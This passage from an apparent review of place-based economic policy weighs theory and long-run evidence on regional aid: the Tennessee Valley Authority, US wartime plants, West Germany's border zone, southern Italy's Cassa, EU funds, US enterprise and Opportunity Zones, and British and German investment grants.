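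- **Cheap rent.** If poor people live there only because they are poor, and would otherwise want the same things as everyone else, the address adds nothing to the tax return. Income taxes may be enough.

Fajgelbaum and Gaubert set out the trade-off for a small grant, paid to residents of a poor place and funded by people elsewhere:

net gain = extra good that the money does in the poor place − income tax lost when people move there for lower pay

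Suppose 10,000 households in a poor district each receive $1,000, and a dollar does 20 percent more good there than elsewhere. Spending the money there is therefore worth an extra $2 million. Now suppose each household that moves in earns $15,000 less than before and so pays $3,000 less tax. If 100 households move in, the government loses $0.3 million in tax and the grants are worthwhile. If 1,000 move in, it loses $3 million and the grants do more harm than good, even before counting the grants that the newcomers collect.

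Gaubert, Kline and colleagues fitted their model to America's Empowerment Zones, a federal programme for very poor districts. For the urban zones, the best policy was a modest grant and lower tax rates on small earnings, worth close to what the programme's wage credits provided. For the rural zones, it was a smaller grant and larger tax cuts. In both cases, the best amount of aid fell as they assumed more people would move, and at high enough rates of moving, the poor areas would pay the rest of the country.

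Davis and Gregory's *Place-Based Redistribution in Location Choice Models* raises a more basic problem with using location data alone to decide how much aid to give. Researchers infer how attached people are to places from where they choose to live, but many different patterns of attachment would produce the same choices, and each implies a different ideal amount of aid. Davis and Gregory propose choosing the pattern that implies no transfers unless there is a separate reason for them, such as a spillover or a difference in need between groups. The Empowerment Zone figures are therefore better evidence that some aid can be justified than of how much is justified.

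Place can also be a crude guide to need. Austin and colleagues found that the state a man lives in explains only 1.1 percent of the variation in incomes, and much smaller census areas explain 6.6 percent. A transfer to a poor state would therefore go to many people who are comfortably off. Poverty is far more concentrated in particular neighbourhoods. In the poorest 1 percent of American census tracts, which usually have a few thousand residents each, 64 percent of people are poor, compared with 13 percent nationally, according to Gaubert, Kline and colleagues. A cash grant to those tracts would go mostly to poor people, but most of the country's poor live elsewhere. A small tract is also easier to move into than a whole state.

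### People who cannot or will not move

The benchmark assumption that people move freely fits many towns badly. Workers exposed to Chinese imports were less likely than others to take a job elsewhere, and in most rich countries few people change region in a given year. If residents stay and few outsiders arrive, landlords capture less of the aid and taxpayers waste less on people who move to get it.

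That weakens the case against aid, but it does not show that aid to a place is better than cash payments to people. An unemployed machinist who will never leave town can receive unemployment insurance there. Place-based aid is justified only if it provides something cash cannot, such as a job within driving distance. Austin and colleagues believe a job can matter a great deal, because being out of work is far worse than low-paid work on many measures of well-being.

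The reason people stay also affects which policy suits them. Someone who wants to leave but has no savings for a deposit needs a loan or a moving grant, and a subsidised factory may keep that person from a better job elsewhere. Other people face barriers that governments created. Americans who move to another state may have to reapply for public health insurance, and workers in jobs that need a state licence move between states 36 percent less often than similar workers in other jobs. Removing those barriers could be cheaper than subsidising employers. Someone who stays to care for a parent would gain little from help with moving and has the strongest claim to help where they live.

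Fajgelbaum and Gaubert add a fairness argument. People with strong ties to a low-wage region have less to spend than people whose ties happen to be in a rich one. Governments cannot see how attached each person is to a place, but a transfer to the poor region is a rough way to compensate those with strong ties to it.

Another argument for aid is that it works as insurance. In 1969 people in Detroit earned more than people in Boston, but by the time Austin and colleagues wrote, Bostonians were 40 percent richer. Detroit workers could not have bought insurance against that reversal, which would have reduced the value of their houses as well as their chances of a good job. A standing promise to help regions after a collapse would provide some of that insurance. Like other insurance, it could encourage people to take more risks, such as buying a house in a town with one employer. Insurance between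 states would also do little to reduce inequality, since most differences in income are between people in the same state.

The case for aiding a place because its residents are unlikely to move probably weakens over time. A 55-year-old may stay whatever happens, but their children will choose where to live, and young people tend to go where the jobs are. The longer the aid lasts, the more it influences that choice, and the closer the town comes to the benchmark case in which newcomers and landlords gain.

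### A checklist for a real region

A region should have at least one of these reasons for aid:

- **Many residents are out of work and would take a job.** Compare the employment rate of people aged 25 to 54 in the whole commuting area with the national rate over about ten years, so that a brief slump does not decide the matter. Leave out people too ill to work.
- **A firm would do more for its neighbours here than in the place it would otherwise choose.** Ask for an estimate in dollars for both places. If nobody can supply one, count the spillover as zero.
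- **Need is concentrated here in a way that taxes and benefits miss.** Check the poverty rate, and find out why poor people live here. Cheap rent alone is a weak reason.

The aid should then pass all of these tests:

| Test | Evidence to collect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Will residents keep the benefit? | Empty homes, ease of building, share of residents who rent | Few vacancies and many renters |
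| Will outsiders move in for the aid? | Recent arrivals, length-of-residence rules | Many arrivals who leave better-paid work |
| Will jobless residents get the jobs? | Previous address and job status of new hires | Most hires come from other jobs or other places |
| Is the net cost reasonable? | (Subsidy − benefits saved − taxes gained) ÷ extra people in work | Most of the money pays for jobs that already existed |
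| Does another place lose as much? | Where the firms and workers came from | The jobs moved from a region that is just as poor |
| Would help for individuals do more? | Results of wage top-ups, retraining or moving grants for similar people | The same people would gain more from a cheque or a move |

The checklist rules out a job subsidy early on for San Francisco, one of Bartik's two Californian counties. Most people of working age there already have jobs, and tight limits on building mean that newcomers would push up rents. Fresno, the other county, may have a case for aid, because matching San Francisco's employment rate would put another 14,000 people in work for every 100,000 residents aged 25 to 54. Before spending anything, a government would still need to find out how many of those people want a job, whether Fresno has homes to spare, and who has filled the jobs that opened there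 in recent years.

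## Did large public investment leave lasting gains?

To see whether gains last after the spending stops, economists study programmes that ended decades ago or regions that lost their funding. They have followed five large programmes closely: the Tennessee Valley Authority, America's wartime factories, West Germany's aid to its eastern border, Italy's investment in its south, and the European Union's regional funds. In the first four, at least some of the aided places stayed larger or busier long after the money stopped. It is less clear whether existing residents or the country as a whole gained.

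### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In 1930 about three in five workers in the Tennessee Valley farmed, and few homes had electricity. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to modernise the region, which covered 163 counties across nearly all of Tennessee and parts of the surrounding states. The Authority built dams, roads and a 650-mile navigation canal, and sold most of its power inside the region at reduced rates to attract factories.

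Federal funding totaled about $20 billion in 2000 dollars, nearly three quarters of it between 1940 and 1958. In the early 1950s it was worth about $750 a year to a typical household, a tenth of its income. In 1959 Congress made the power system pay for itself, and the subsidies soon became negligible.

President Roosevelt wanted more regional authorities like the Tennessee Valley Authority, and Congress considered bills to create them in 1937 and 1945. Observers expected the bills to pass, but political infighting stopped them. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) compared the valley with the places those bills would have covered, estimating the boundaries because the bills did not list counties. They also compared it with the rest of the South and the rest of the country, adjusting for differences in 1920 and 1930. After that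 adjustment, the valley and the other areas had grown at similar rates between 1900 and 1940.

The table shows how much faster or slower jobs grew in the valley than in the comparison areas, in percentage points per decade.

| Jobs | 1940–60, with large subsidies | 1960–2000, with little subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | +11 to +12 | −13 to −16 |
| Manufacturing | +10 to +12 | +3 to +4 |

The farm gains disappeared after the funding ended, but factory jobs kept growing faster than elsewhere for forty years. Factory wages hardly rose, probably because so many people were willing to leave farms or move to the region for the work. Family incomes grew roughly 2 percent a decade faster than elsewhere because factory jobs paid more than farm jobs.

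Kline and Moretti attribute the long-lasting factory growth to agglomeration spillovers. They estimate that when a county has 10 percent more factory jobs, employers there want 4 to 4.7 percent more factory workers a decade later. If dams and roads directly add 10 percent to a county's factory jobs, spillovers add about 4.5 percent in the next decade and about 2 percent in the one after, and the total gain levels off near 18 percent. Growth continues after the spending ends, but the whole gain gradually disappears if the dams and roads wear out. Kline and Moretti therefore expect the valley to return eventually to where it would have been without the Authority.

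Kline and Moretti also used a model to study the Tennessee Valley Authority's effect on the whole country. They estimate that its infrastructure raised manufacturing productivity by about 9 percent in the valley and 0.3 percent nationally between 1940 and 1960. They value this gain at $23.8 billion or more, compared with costs of $17.3 billion. In their model, the spillovers added nothing to the national total because losses elsewhere cancelled the valley's gain, though Fajgelbaum and Gaubert dispute this. If Kline and Moretti are right, the country gained from the infrastructure itself, not from concentrating investment in one region.

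It is also unclear which part of the project produced the gains. An earlier study that Kline and Moretti cite found that electricity contracts with the Authority had little effect on local manufacturing output, although cheap power is the popular explanation.

### Factories built for a war

During the Second World War, the US military wanted new plants spread around the country so that an attack or bottleneck in one place could not stop production. Firms would not risk their own money on huge factories in scattered towns, so the government paid for them. The plants made aircraft, steel, aluminium, synthetic rubber and ammunition. After the war, the government sold many of them to private firms and kept others for military production.

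*The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) compares counties that received a large plant with counties of similar population that did not, excluding the main manufacturing centres. Military planners had chosen the sites quickly, for reasons that had little to do with local prospects. The two groups had looked alike for decades before 1940.

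*Do Place-Based Industrial Interventions Help "Left-Behind" Workers?* (Garin, 2025) compares 90 counties with plants to 1,400 without. Soon after the war, the counties with plants had about 30 percent more manufacturing jobs. People moved in more gradually, until the population was about 20 percent larger, and that gap lasted. In the postwar decades, factory pay was about 10 percent higher and the typical family's income 7 to 8 percent higher. By 2000, the share of jobs in manufacturing had fallen back to the level of the comparison counties. The employment rate changed little throughout, so the plants mostly gave people better jobs rather than employing people who would otherwise have been out of work.

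Garin and Rothbaum checked whether newcomers had taken all of those better jobs by linking birth records to later tax returns for people born in the two groups of counties before the war. Men from counties that got a plant earned about $1,200 (2.5 percent) more a year as adults, in 2020 prices. Sons of the poorest families gained about $1,800 a year, while sons of the richest gained nothing. Women's own earnings did not rise, because employers largely kept them out of the blue-collar jobs that paid more.

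The gain came from the jobs available when these boys grew up. Those who had been toddlers when the plant opened did no better than those who had been teenagers, so a longer childhood in a richer town does not explain it. The increase in schooling was also too small to explain it. The whole effect came from men who stayed in the county where they were born, which is encouraging for families who do not move. This is the strongest evidence from any of these programmes that residents gained.

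Garin estimates that the plants raised these men's pre-tax pay by roughly $1.15 for each dollar of net cost to the government. The 90 plants cost about $60 billion in 2020 prices, and the government recovered about 40 percent of that by selling them, leaving $36 billion. If 1.2 million men each earned $1,200 more a year over a 40-year career, the extra pay was worth about $34 billion in present value. At a tax rate of 20 percent, the government got back about $7 billion of it, so the net cost was about $29 billion. After tax, the men kept about $27 billion, or 93 cents per dollar of net cost. Neither estimate includes the gains to older workers or the losses to any town that lost a factory because a firm bought a cheap war plant instead.

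Other research on wartime spending is less favourable. Taylor Jaworski found that war investment in the South did not increase manufacturing in the long run. Garin and Rothbaum, who count only large government-funded plants, found effects in the South similar to those elsewhere. The results may differ because the studies count different things as investment.

Finland had a comparable experience after the Second World War, when it had to pay the Soviet Union reparations in industrial goods and so expanded the industries that made them. Garin reports that Matti Mitrunen found adults in the affected regions were more likely to leave farming and had higher incomes into the 1970s. Their children got more education and earned more.

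### West Germany's eastern border

The Iron Curtain cut nearby West German towns off from their old markets, and the government feared people and firms would leave. From 1971 it gave special aid to every district with at least half its land or people within 40 kilometres of the border with East Germany or Czechoslovakia. Firms there could recover up to about half the cost of a new investment through grants and tax deductions. The government also paid for roads, housing, schools and day care. Estimates of the programme's cost in the 1980s range from 1.3 to 2.5 billion euros a year in 2010 prices, or 194 to 373 euros per resident. After reunification the money went to the former East, and the programme ended in 1994.

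In *The Persistent Effects of Place-Based Policy*, von Ehrlich and Seidel (2015) compared municipalities just inside the zone with those just outside. They also used the 40-kilometre rule itself, which did not follow any older boundary. In 1986, while the aid was being paid, income per square kilometre was 30 to 50 percent higher inside. In 2010, 16 years after the aid ended, the gap was just as large. Population density was 20 to 40 percent higher in both years, so most of the extra income came from having more people in the same area.

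Agglomeration spillovers cannot explain the gap. Firms a few hundred metres either side of the zone's border are about equally close to suppliers and skilled workers, so the benefits of being near them should not change sharply at the border. The cause must be something that stopped at the border and lasted. Von Ehrlich and Seidel point to industrial parks, roads, power lines and sewers, which towns could maintain for less than the cost of building new ones elsewhere. The later journal version of *The Persistent Effects of Place-Based Policy* gives more weight to town finances. Extra firms and residents raised tax revenue, which councils used to keep investing after the federal aid ended.

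Much of the gain came from activity moving in from nearby. Firms had a strong reason to move a short distance into the zone, and von Ehrlich and Seidel found sizeable losses among the towns just outside it. Their estimates suggest a small net effect. Land rents rose by around 30 percent, which roughly cancelled the rise in income per person, so the clearest beneficiaries were people who had owned land before 1971.

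### Southern Italy

In 1950 income per head in southern Italy was about half that of the rest of the country. The government set up the Cassa per il Mezzogiorno (Fund for the South), which spent an average of about 1 percent of national output a year for more than forty years. Cerrato and Filippucci (2025), in *How Big Is the Big Push?*, calculate that the programme was 17 times the size of the Tennessee Valley Authority. In its first decade the fund spent mainly on land improvement, water and roads. From 1957 it shifted its emphasis to grants and cheap loans for factories.

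In *State intervention and economic growth in Southern Italy*, Felice and Lepore (2016) use the agency's yearly reports to assess its work. They judge it effective for its first two decades, when its engineers and planners had a good deal of independence, and increasingly wasteful from the 1970s. The national figures fit that judgement. Income per head in the centre and north was 2 times the southern level in 1951 and 1.6 times in 1971. The ratio then stayed at 1.6 for twenty years, although the agency's spending peaked in that period. We cannot tell from these figures how much of the earlier catching up the agency caused, because millions of southerners were also moving north.

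#### The suburbs that kept growing

The programme gave extra help to selected industrial areas, each built around a large city. By law, an area had to include every municipality that bordered the city, regardless of merit, while those one step further out could be included or left out. In *Place-Based Industrial Policies and Local Development in the Long Run*, Incoronato and Lattanzio (2026) used this rule to compare the bordering municipalities with those just beyond them, which had looked similar before the policy.

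When the policy wound down in the late 1970s, the inner ring had about 40 more workers per square kilometre. By 2011 the difference was about 60. Factory jobs drove the growth during the subsidy years and then levelled off. Services, which got almost no subsidy, drove it after that. Shops and restaurants grew first, followed from the 1980s by computing and business services. Wages and education levels also rose and stayed higher.

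Incoronato and Lattanzio trace the later growth to the kind of factories the policy attracted. Many were in high-technology industries, which trained skilled workers whom service firms could hire. Those factories also bought more consulting, personnel and other business services than simpler ones would have. The cost per job in 2011 was about $25,000, or nearly $38,000 including the damage done by the taxes that funded the policy. Incoronato and Lattanzio estimate local gains of 86 billion euros between 1991 and 2011, close to the policy's cost of 88 billion.

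Incoronato and Lattanzio found that the same agency's money did far less in municipalities just inside the northern edge of its territory, which received about as much per resident. Factory jobs rose there while the grants lasted and then fell back. Skilled services never arrived, and any gain in wages had disappeared by 2011. These places were mountainous and far from big cities, and in 1951 they had less than half as many workers per square kilometre as the suburbs. Cerrato and Filippucci, who studied the same boundary with different methods, found that job gains there lasted up to 20 years after the programme. It is therefore less certain that aid failed in the remoter places than that it succeeded in the suburbs.

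#### What the rest of Italy lost

Cerrato and Filippucci used a broader definition of the industrial areas and compared towns inside them with similar southern towns outside. Towns inside received about 10,000 euros more per resident over the life of the programme and had 28 percent more jobs in 2011. Migration accounted for almost all of the extra jobs in the aided provinces, mainly because fewer people left. Output per worker and the employment rate showed no clear change. Incoronato and Lattanzio, however, found more people in work or looking for it in the suburbs they studied, so the two studies disagree about whether residents became more likely to work.

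The programme kept workers in the south who would otherwise have moved north. In Cerrato and Filippucci's model, it raised southern output in 2011 by 19 percent, lowered output in the rest of Italy by 2.7 percent, and raised national output by 1.6 percent. Losses elsewhere cancelled about half the southern gain. The benefits still exceeded the costs, by a ratio of 1.34 to 1. But spreading the same money equally per head across Italy would have done more good, because the programme put more public capital into the south than the region could use well and kept people away from more productive jobs. That comparison depends on an assumption Cerrato and Filippucci had to make about how productive extra investment in the north would have been.

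### European Union regional funds

Since 1989 the EU has given its largest regional transfers to regions with income per head below a set level. Regions just above and just below that level may differ little except in whether they get the money, so researchers can compare them.

*Effects of EU Regional Policy* (Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich, 2018) covers successive rounds of funding from 1989 to 2013. It finds that aid raised growth while a region qualified, but that the effect did not last long. Regions that lost their eligibility grew more slowly afterwards. Governments design this aid to end once a region has become richer, so a gain that depends on continued aid is a poor result.

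The average also hides big differences between regions. In *Absorptive capacity and the growth and investment effects of regional transfers*, the same three economists found that only about 30 percent of the regions turned the money into faster growth in income per head, and only about 21 percent turned it into more investment. These were the regions with enough skilled people and good enough government. Absorptive capacity is a region's ability to put money to use. A new business park needs firms with staff who can run modern equipment, and a council needs officials who can choose a sensible road and get it finished. In a 2015 briefing, *Regional transfers in Europe*, the same economists suggest that weak skills and institutions are the likely reason some poorer countries gained less than expected.

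This is a problem for any government that wants to help the worst-off places, because they often have the fewest skilled workers and the weakest administration. Within aided regions, the gains have also gone largely to the people who needed them least. Garin cites one study in which EU funds raised the incomes of richer households much more than those of poorer ones. In another, cuts to EU support in Italy lowered average earnings, but only because the highest earners' earnings fell.

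### Appalachia and universities

Congress created the Appalachian Regional Commission in 1965 to support development in a poor upland region spanning 13 American states. Much of its money went to highways. Because the commission is still running, it provides no evidence of what happens after aid ends. Glaeser and Gottlieb (2008) found no clear lasting effect on the region's growth, but that does not prove the commission failed. It spread modest sums over hundreds of counties, and the small effect of such spending is hard to separate from everything else that happened there.

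A university seems a promising local investment for a service economy. It usually stays when a subsidy ends, it hires cleaners and technicians as well as professors, and it trains people other employers want. But the recovery of the well-educated cities that Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli studied does not show what a new university would do for a town that has never had one. A fairer test would follow Kline and Moretti's design and compare towns that got a college with towns that nearly did. Even if the college towns grew faster, their laid-off workers might gain little, and the graduates could leave.

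### What the lasting cases share

| Programme | Years of heavy funding | Public money | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Valley Authority | 1940–58 | Up to $150 per resident a year (2000 prices) | Faster growth in factory jobs for 40 years |
| US wartime plants | 1940–45 | About $60 billion in 90 counties (2020 prices) | Larger population, higher factory pay |
| West German border zone | 1971–94 | 194 to 373 euros per resident a year in the 1980s (2010 prices) | Denser population and income, higher rents |
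| Southern Italy's industrial areas | 1960s and 1970s | About 10,000 euros more per resident than similar towns, in total (2010 prices) | More jobs, especially in skilled services |
| EU regional funds | Since 1989 | About 230 euros per resident a year where aid was heaviest | Little in most regions |

The amount of money spent does not explain why some gains lasted and others did not. The border zone received about as much per resident as the EU's most heavily aided regions. In Italy, suburbs that kept growing received similar sums to mountain towns where factory jobs faded. Longer funding does not help much either. The wartime plants took about five years to build, while Italy's programme ran for over forty years and had its best results in the first half.

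The places with lasting gains had something useful left over and somebody with a reason to maintain it. The Authority's customers paid to keep the dams running, the firms that bought war plants kept producing in them, and border towns spent their higher tax revenue on local infrastructure. An insurance office or a call centre needs little more than a building and a fast connection, so its owner can leave more easily than the owner of a steelworks. In a service economy, a rail link, hospital or college that many employers and residents use is therefore a safer investment than premises for one firm.

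The move into manufacturing will be hard to repeat. In Tennessee and in Finland, people became better off by leaving farms for factories, and a region can do that only once. The wartime plants also opened in unusual conditions. They needed workers fast, so they trained people with no experience. By 1946, union contracts covered more than 80 percent of production workers in war-related industries. For years afterwards, American manufacturers had few foreign rivals. Garin re-examined large American plants that opened in the 1980s and early 1990s and found that they brought jobs without raising average pay. New plants rely more on machines and temporary staff, and fewer have unions.

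Skilled services kept the Italian suburbs growing for decades after their factories stopped adding jobs, which is a reason not to give up on services. But those suburbs also had a big city next door and a generation of workers trained in high-technology factories. A town whose main employer was an office might have a similar pool of skills, but those skills would help only if other employers wanted them.

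Skills are the feature a government can most easily plan for. They helped the EU regions that gained, and the Italian areas built them up over time. Garin suggests governments combine investment in a new industry with training, so that local people can get the specialised jobs it brings. No programme in the table did this on a large scale by design. The wartime plants came closest, because they had no other way to find enough workers.

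Researchers disagree about whether aid does more in strong places or weak ones. Italy and West Germany got more from aid to denser places. In the United States, a dollar spent on war plants added more people and factory jobs in counties with poor access to markets, though family incomes rose about as much in both kinds of county. The number of available workers may explain the difference. The military would not put a plant where there were too few people to staff it, whereas many of Italy's mountain towns had very few workers. If so, an isolated town can benefit from a large investment as long as it has enough workers within reach.

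Timing, which governments don't control, also helped. The Authority built its dams while American manufacturing was growing, and Kline and Moretti warn that their results may not apply to other industries and periods.

### The bias towards famous successes

All these studies have a careful comparison group, which shows what a programme did to the places it aided but not whether that programme was typical. Economists can study long-run effects only where records survive and the effect is big enough to measure, so they choose large, well-documented programmes. They are also more likely to hear about a programme if the place did well afterwards.

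If researchers are more likely to study successful programmes, published studies can greatly overstate how often programmes succeed. Suppose governments run 100 programmes and 10 leave lasting gains. If researchers study 8 of those 10 and only 8 of the other 90, half of the published studies will show success, although only a tenth of the programmes succeeded. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

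Incoronato and Lattanzio cite several industrial programmes elsewhere in which the aided places boomed but then could not move beyond the subsidised industry. Their own comparison within Italy shows that conclusions about the Cassa depend heavily on which places a researcher studies. It would look successful to someone who studied only the suburbs of southern cities, but might look like a waste if the study covered only the northern edge of its territory.

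The evidence on the Tennessee Valley Authority has a similar gap. Roosevelt hoped to repeat the program in other river basins, but Congress never agreed. The comparison counties show how those regions grew without such aid, but not whether seven authorities competing for factories at once would each have achieved as much as one did alone.

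## Did tax breaks and subsidies to firms create lasting jobs?

Unlike a dam, which remains after the government stops paying for it, a subsidy to a firm leaves behind only what the firm did because of the money and chooses to keep. According to Bartik, state and local governments in the United States spend more than $50 billion a year on developing particular businesses and industries, mostly through tax breaks.

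Much of the money spent on tax breaks and subsidies pays for things firms would have done anyway, which economists call a windfall. Suppose a state pays $20,000 for each of 1,000 new jobs. If the firms would have created 900 of them regardless, the state has spent $20 million on 100 additional jobs, or $200,000 each. *Lessons Learned and Ignored in U.S. Place-Based Policymaking* (Freedman and Neumark, 2024) reports that estimates of the windfall share for hiring credits are often above 90 percent. Even at that rate, hiring credits can be cheaper than the alternatives.

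### State enterprise zones

American states began creating enterprise zones in the early 1980s, with support from both left and right. Firms in a zone could claim some mix of hiring credits, investment credits, cheap loans and relief from local taxes.

In *Heterogeneous Effects of State Enterprise Zone Programs*, Neumark and Young (2020) followed census tracts in 13 states that became enterprise zones in the 1990s. They tracked these tracts to 2010, while most earlier studies had stopped after a few years. They used old maps from state agencies to drop comparison tracts that had later become zones themselves. They found no consistent benefit for jobs, pay or poverty, and the longer-run effects were if anything negative. When they grouped the states by type of incentive, they did not find one that worked.

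The main contrary evidence is a 2011 study by John Ham and co-authors, which found that state enterprise zones cut poverty sharply. Neumark and Young (2019) reexamined its data in *Enterprise zones, poverty, and labor market outcomes* and attributed much of that result to an error. Texas is a more solid exception, with a modest positive effect on residents' employment.

Many early zones offered too little to matter. Their incentives were worth less than a 7 percent cut in wages, and a firm could easily lose that benefit if it had to pay slightly more to attract staff there. California's credits were generous, but firms could claim them for workers hired up to four years earlier, and tax advisers advertised their help in finding old claims. Credits that employers learned about only after hiring could not have caused those hires. Zones whose managers concentrated on these claims created fewer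 jobs than others.

Rules that steer jobs towards poor residents also affect which firms take part. Texas required 25 to 35 percent of a participating firm's new employees to be disadvantaged or to live in a zone, and large retail chains signed up disproportionately. Shops mostly serve local customers, so a subsidised store is likely to take much of its business from nearby stores.

### Why the Empowerment Zones did better

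In 1993 Congress authorised a federal version, and cities competed for it. Six urban areas won full status: Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York, and Philadelphia with neighbouring Camden. The average zone covered ten square miles and had a poverty rate of 48 percent.

Employers could claim a tax credit of 20 percent of the first $15,000 they paid each year to anyone who lived and worked in the zone. The credit was worth up to $3,000 a year per worker, in places where the average worker earned about $16,000. Each zone also got up to $100 million in grants to spend on business advice, training, housing or youth services. The grants and credits cost about $850 per resident between 1994 and 2000.

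*Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy* (Busso, Gregory and Kline, 2013) compares federal Empowerment Zones with neighbourhoods that applied and failed, or that won in a later round. Local governments had nominated the comparison areas too, so they were probably like the zones in ways that census figures miss. Over the 1990s, jobs in the zones grew by 12 to 21 percent relative to the comparison areas. Weekly pay rose by about 8 to 13 percent for residents who worked inside the zone. Few people moved in and rents barely changed, and in theory residents keep most of a subsidy under those conditions.

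The three economists put the total gain in workers' pay at $296 million a year. Their summary, *Results of the federal urban Empowerment Zone program*, breaks this figure down. Only $109 million, the gain for residents working in the zone, comes from a clearly measured effect. The rest comes from small increases for commuters and for residents who worked elsewhere, either of which could be zero. The federal government paid $55 million in wage credits in 2000 and had been spending a little over $60 million a year on grants. So on a cautious count, workers gained about as much as the programme cost, before counting any effect of the grants on housing and safety. On the most pessimistic reading, pay rose by only about $37 million.

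Those estimates imply between 40,000 and 70,000 extra jobs in the zones, at a suspiciously low federal cost of roughly $8,000 to $13,000 each. Andrew Hanson and Shawn Rohlin found that areas bordering the zones lost jobs and businesses, and that these losses could nearly match the gains inside the zones. An earlier study by Hanson found little evidence that the zones raised employment, and C. Lockwood Reynolds and Rohlin found that the benefits went largely to skilled, well-paid people, some of whom had probably moved in. Freedman and Neumark conclude that the evidence is still inconclusive.

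Still, the results look better than those for state zones, and the grants are the most likely reason. The number of zone jobs held by commuters also seems to have risen, by about 10 percent, which the wage credit does not explain because it covered only zone residents. Safer streets and better premises might explain it, since they make a place more attractive to any employer. Later rounds of the programme relied more on tax breaks and did not include the same grants, and most studies of them find smaller effects or none.

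The size of the wage credit and the choice of places may also have mattered. These neighbourhoods were poor enough that few outsiders wanted to live in them, even for a subsidy. Six zones are too few to show how much each feature contributed. It is also unclear whether the gains lasted, because the main study ends in 2000, when firms were still claiming the credits.

### Opportunity Zones

The Opportunity Zones that Congress created in 2017 are much larger and reward investors rather than employers. Someone who sells shares at a profit can put that profit into a business or building in a zone, pay the tax on it later, and pay no tax on the new investment's gains if they hold it for ten years. At a 20 percent tax rate, this exemption saves the investor $200,000 if a $1 million investment doubles in value, and nothing if it only breaks even.

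Opportunity Zone tax breaks give the biggest rewards to the most profitable projects, which investors were most likely to build anyway. No official judges whether a project needs the help. Governors chose the 8,764 zones from a long list of mostly poor tracts. Some tracts were on the list because students have low incomes, and investors have built student housing there. *The Targeting of Place-Based Policies* (2025) finds that the money tends to go to areas that already had more private investment. The tax breaks cost an estimated $8.2 billion between 2020 and 2024.

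In *Understanding the Employment Effects of Opportunity Zones*, Freedman, Kouchekinia and Neumark (2025) used payroll records up to 2022 that show where people work and where they live. They compared the zones with eligible tracts that governors did not choose. The chosen tracts were already following different trends, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the economists gave more weight to the unchosen tracts whose earlier trends resembled those of the zones.

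On that comparison, the number of jobs in the zones rose by 1.3 percent. Losses in neighboring poor tracts offset about 83 percent of the gain, so the cost of each additional job is nearly six times an estimate based only on jobs inside the zones. Fewer than one in eight of the new jobs went to people living in any Opportunity Zone, and more than three quarters went to people from better-off areas.

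Zone residents held 0.8 percent more jobs than they would have otherwise, but the additional jobs were outside the zones. The increase probably came from people who already had jobs moving in. The zones' populations became more educated and more white, and an unusually high share of residents had arrived within the past year.

Other researchers have reached both more and less favourable results. Alina Arefeva and co-authors found that two-year job growth in city zones was 3.0 to 4.5 percentage points higher, and that adjoining tracts gained as well. Their main results use a commercial database that ends in 2021. When they used the payroll records, they found smaller gains. Studies of online job adverts and of small businesses in New York found little or nothing. The payroll study deserves the most weight on jobs, since its records cover nearly every employee and run a year longer, but the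 studies do disagree about neighbouring areas.

Congress renewed the programme in its 2025 tax law. Benefits for the existing zones end in 2026, new zones take effect in 2027, and governors will pick new ones every ten years after that. The law also gives rural investments larger tax cuts and easier qualifying rules. So far, Freedman and colleagues have found gains only in urban zones. A bigger tax break may help if rural zones did badly because investors ignored them, but if they did attract investment and it produced few jobs, the bigger break will mostly make the programme more expensive.

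### Bidding for a big plant

Many American towns hope a single large employer will bring growth. In 2010, Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti published a test of whether that works. They compared counties that had won a large plant with the runners-up, which were good stand-ins because the firm had seriously considered them. Five years after the new plants opened, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12 percent more productive than those in the losing ones. Spillovers that large might justify a generous subsidy, as Patrick (2013) notes in *Identifying the Economic Development Effects of Million Dollar Facilities*.

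The average incentive deal that Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar studied was worth $178 million and came with a promise of 1,500 jobs, or about $120,000 a job, according to Route Fifty's *Tax Incentives Fail to Spur Broad Economic Growth, Study Finds* (2020). Employment in the subsidized plant's industry rose by roughly 1,500. But Slattery and Zidar's *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* found no strong evidence of wider growth in the local or state economy.

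The two findings can both be true. A factory that becomes more productive may make more with the same staff, and some of the gain may go to higher wages or rents instead of new hires. For a town whose main problem is people out of work, the finding on jobs is more relevant.

Neither study shows that the subsidy brought the plant. Comparing winners with runners-up measures what a plant is worth to a county once it arrives. If the firm would have chosen that county anyway, the $178 million subsidy added no jobs. If subsidies decided the location in one deal out of four, each job they brought would cost about $475,000. Slattery and Zidar add that as such deals have become more common, subsidy size has become less closely tied to how much the firm invests.

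### Regional grants in Britain and Germany

Britain's Regional Selective Assistance made firms prove more before they got any money. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local policy, firms had to put up 65 percent of a project's cost themselves and show beforehand how it would create jobs. They also had to sell mainly to national or international markets, which would have excluded most of the retailers that did so well from the Texas zones.

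These grants went to struggling plants in struggling areas, so a simple comparison would have made them look worse than they were. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019) instead used changes in the European rules that determine which areas can receive subsidies and how much. Those changes were made for reasons unrelated to any one British town. Raising an area's maximum subsidy by ten percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment there by 10 percent, and unemployment fell.

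The whole effect came from small firms. Large firms took the money and did no more than they would have done without it. An earlier version of the paper, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* by Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, found no effect at firms with more than about 150 employees, put the cost per job at only $6,300, and found no sign that the jobs had come from ineligible areas nearby. Grants plausibly matter more to small firms because they may have good projects that no bank will fund, while large firms can borrow for any project worth doing. The grants did not make firms more productive, so there is little reason to expect efficiency gains to sustain the jobs once a firm has to replace its machines without help.

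Germany's main regional grant scheme paid up to half the investment costs of manufacturing plants in the former East. In *Spillover, Efficiency, and Equity Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies*, Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel (2025) studied later cuts to the subsidy rates and found that each percentage-point cut reduced an area's manufacturing jobs by 1 percent. The cuts also hurt builders and shops, which had never received the grants, and counties that traded with the affected areas.

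The British and German estimates are close. In both, each percentage point of subsidy raised factory employment by about 1 percent. Keeping the jobs required continued subsidies, because a grant towards machinery affects a firm's decisions only until the machinery needs replacing. When the German government offered less for the next round of investment, firms kept fewer workers than they otherwise would have. The German jobs cost about $19,000 each, and Siegloch and colleagues found no evidence that they had moved from other regions.

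### Paying after the jobs appear

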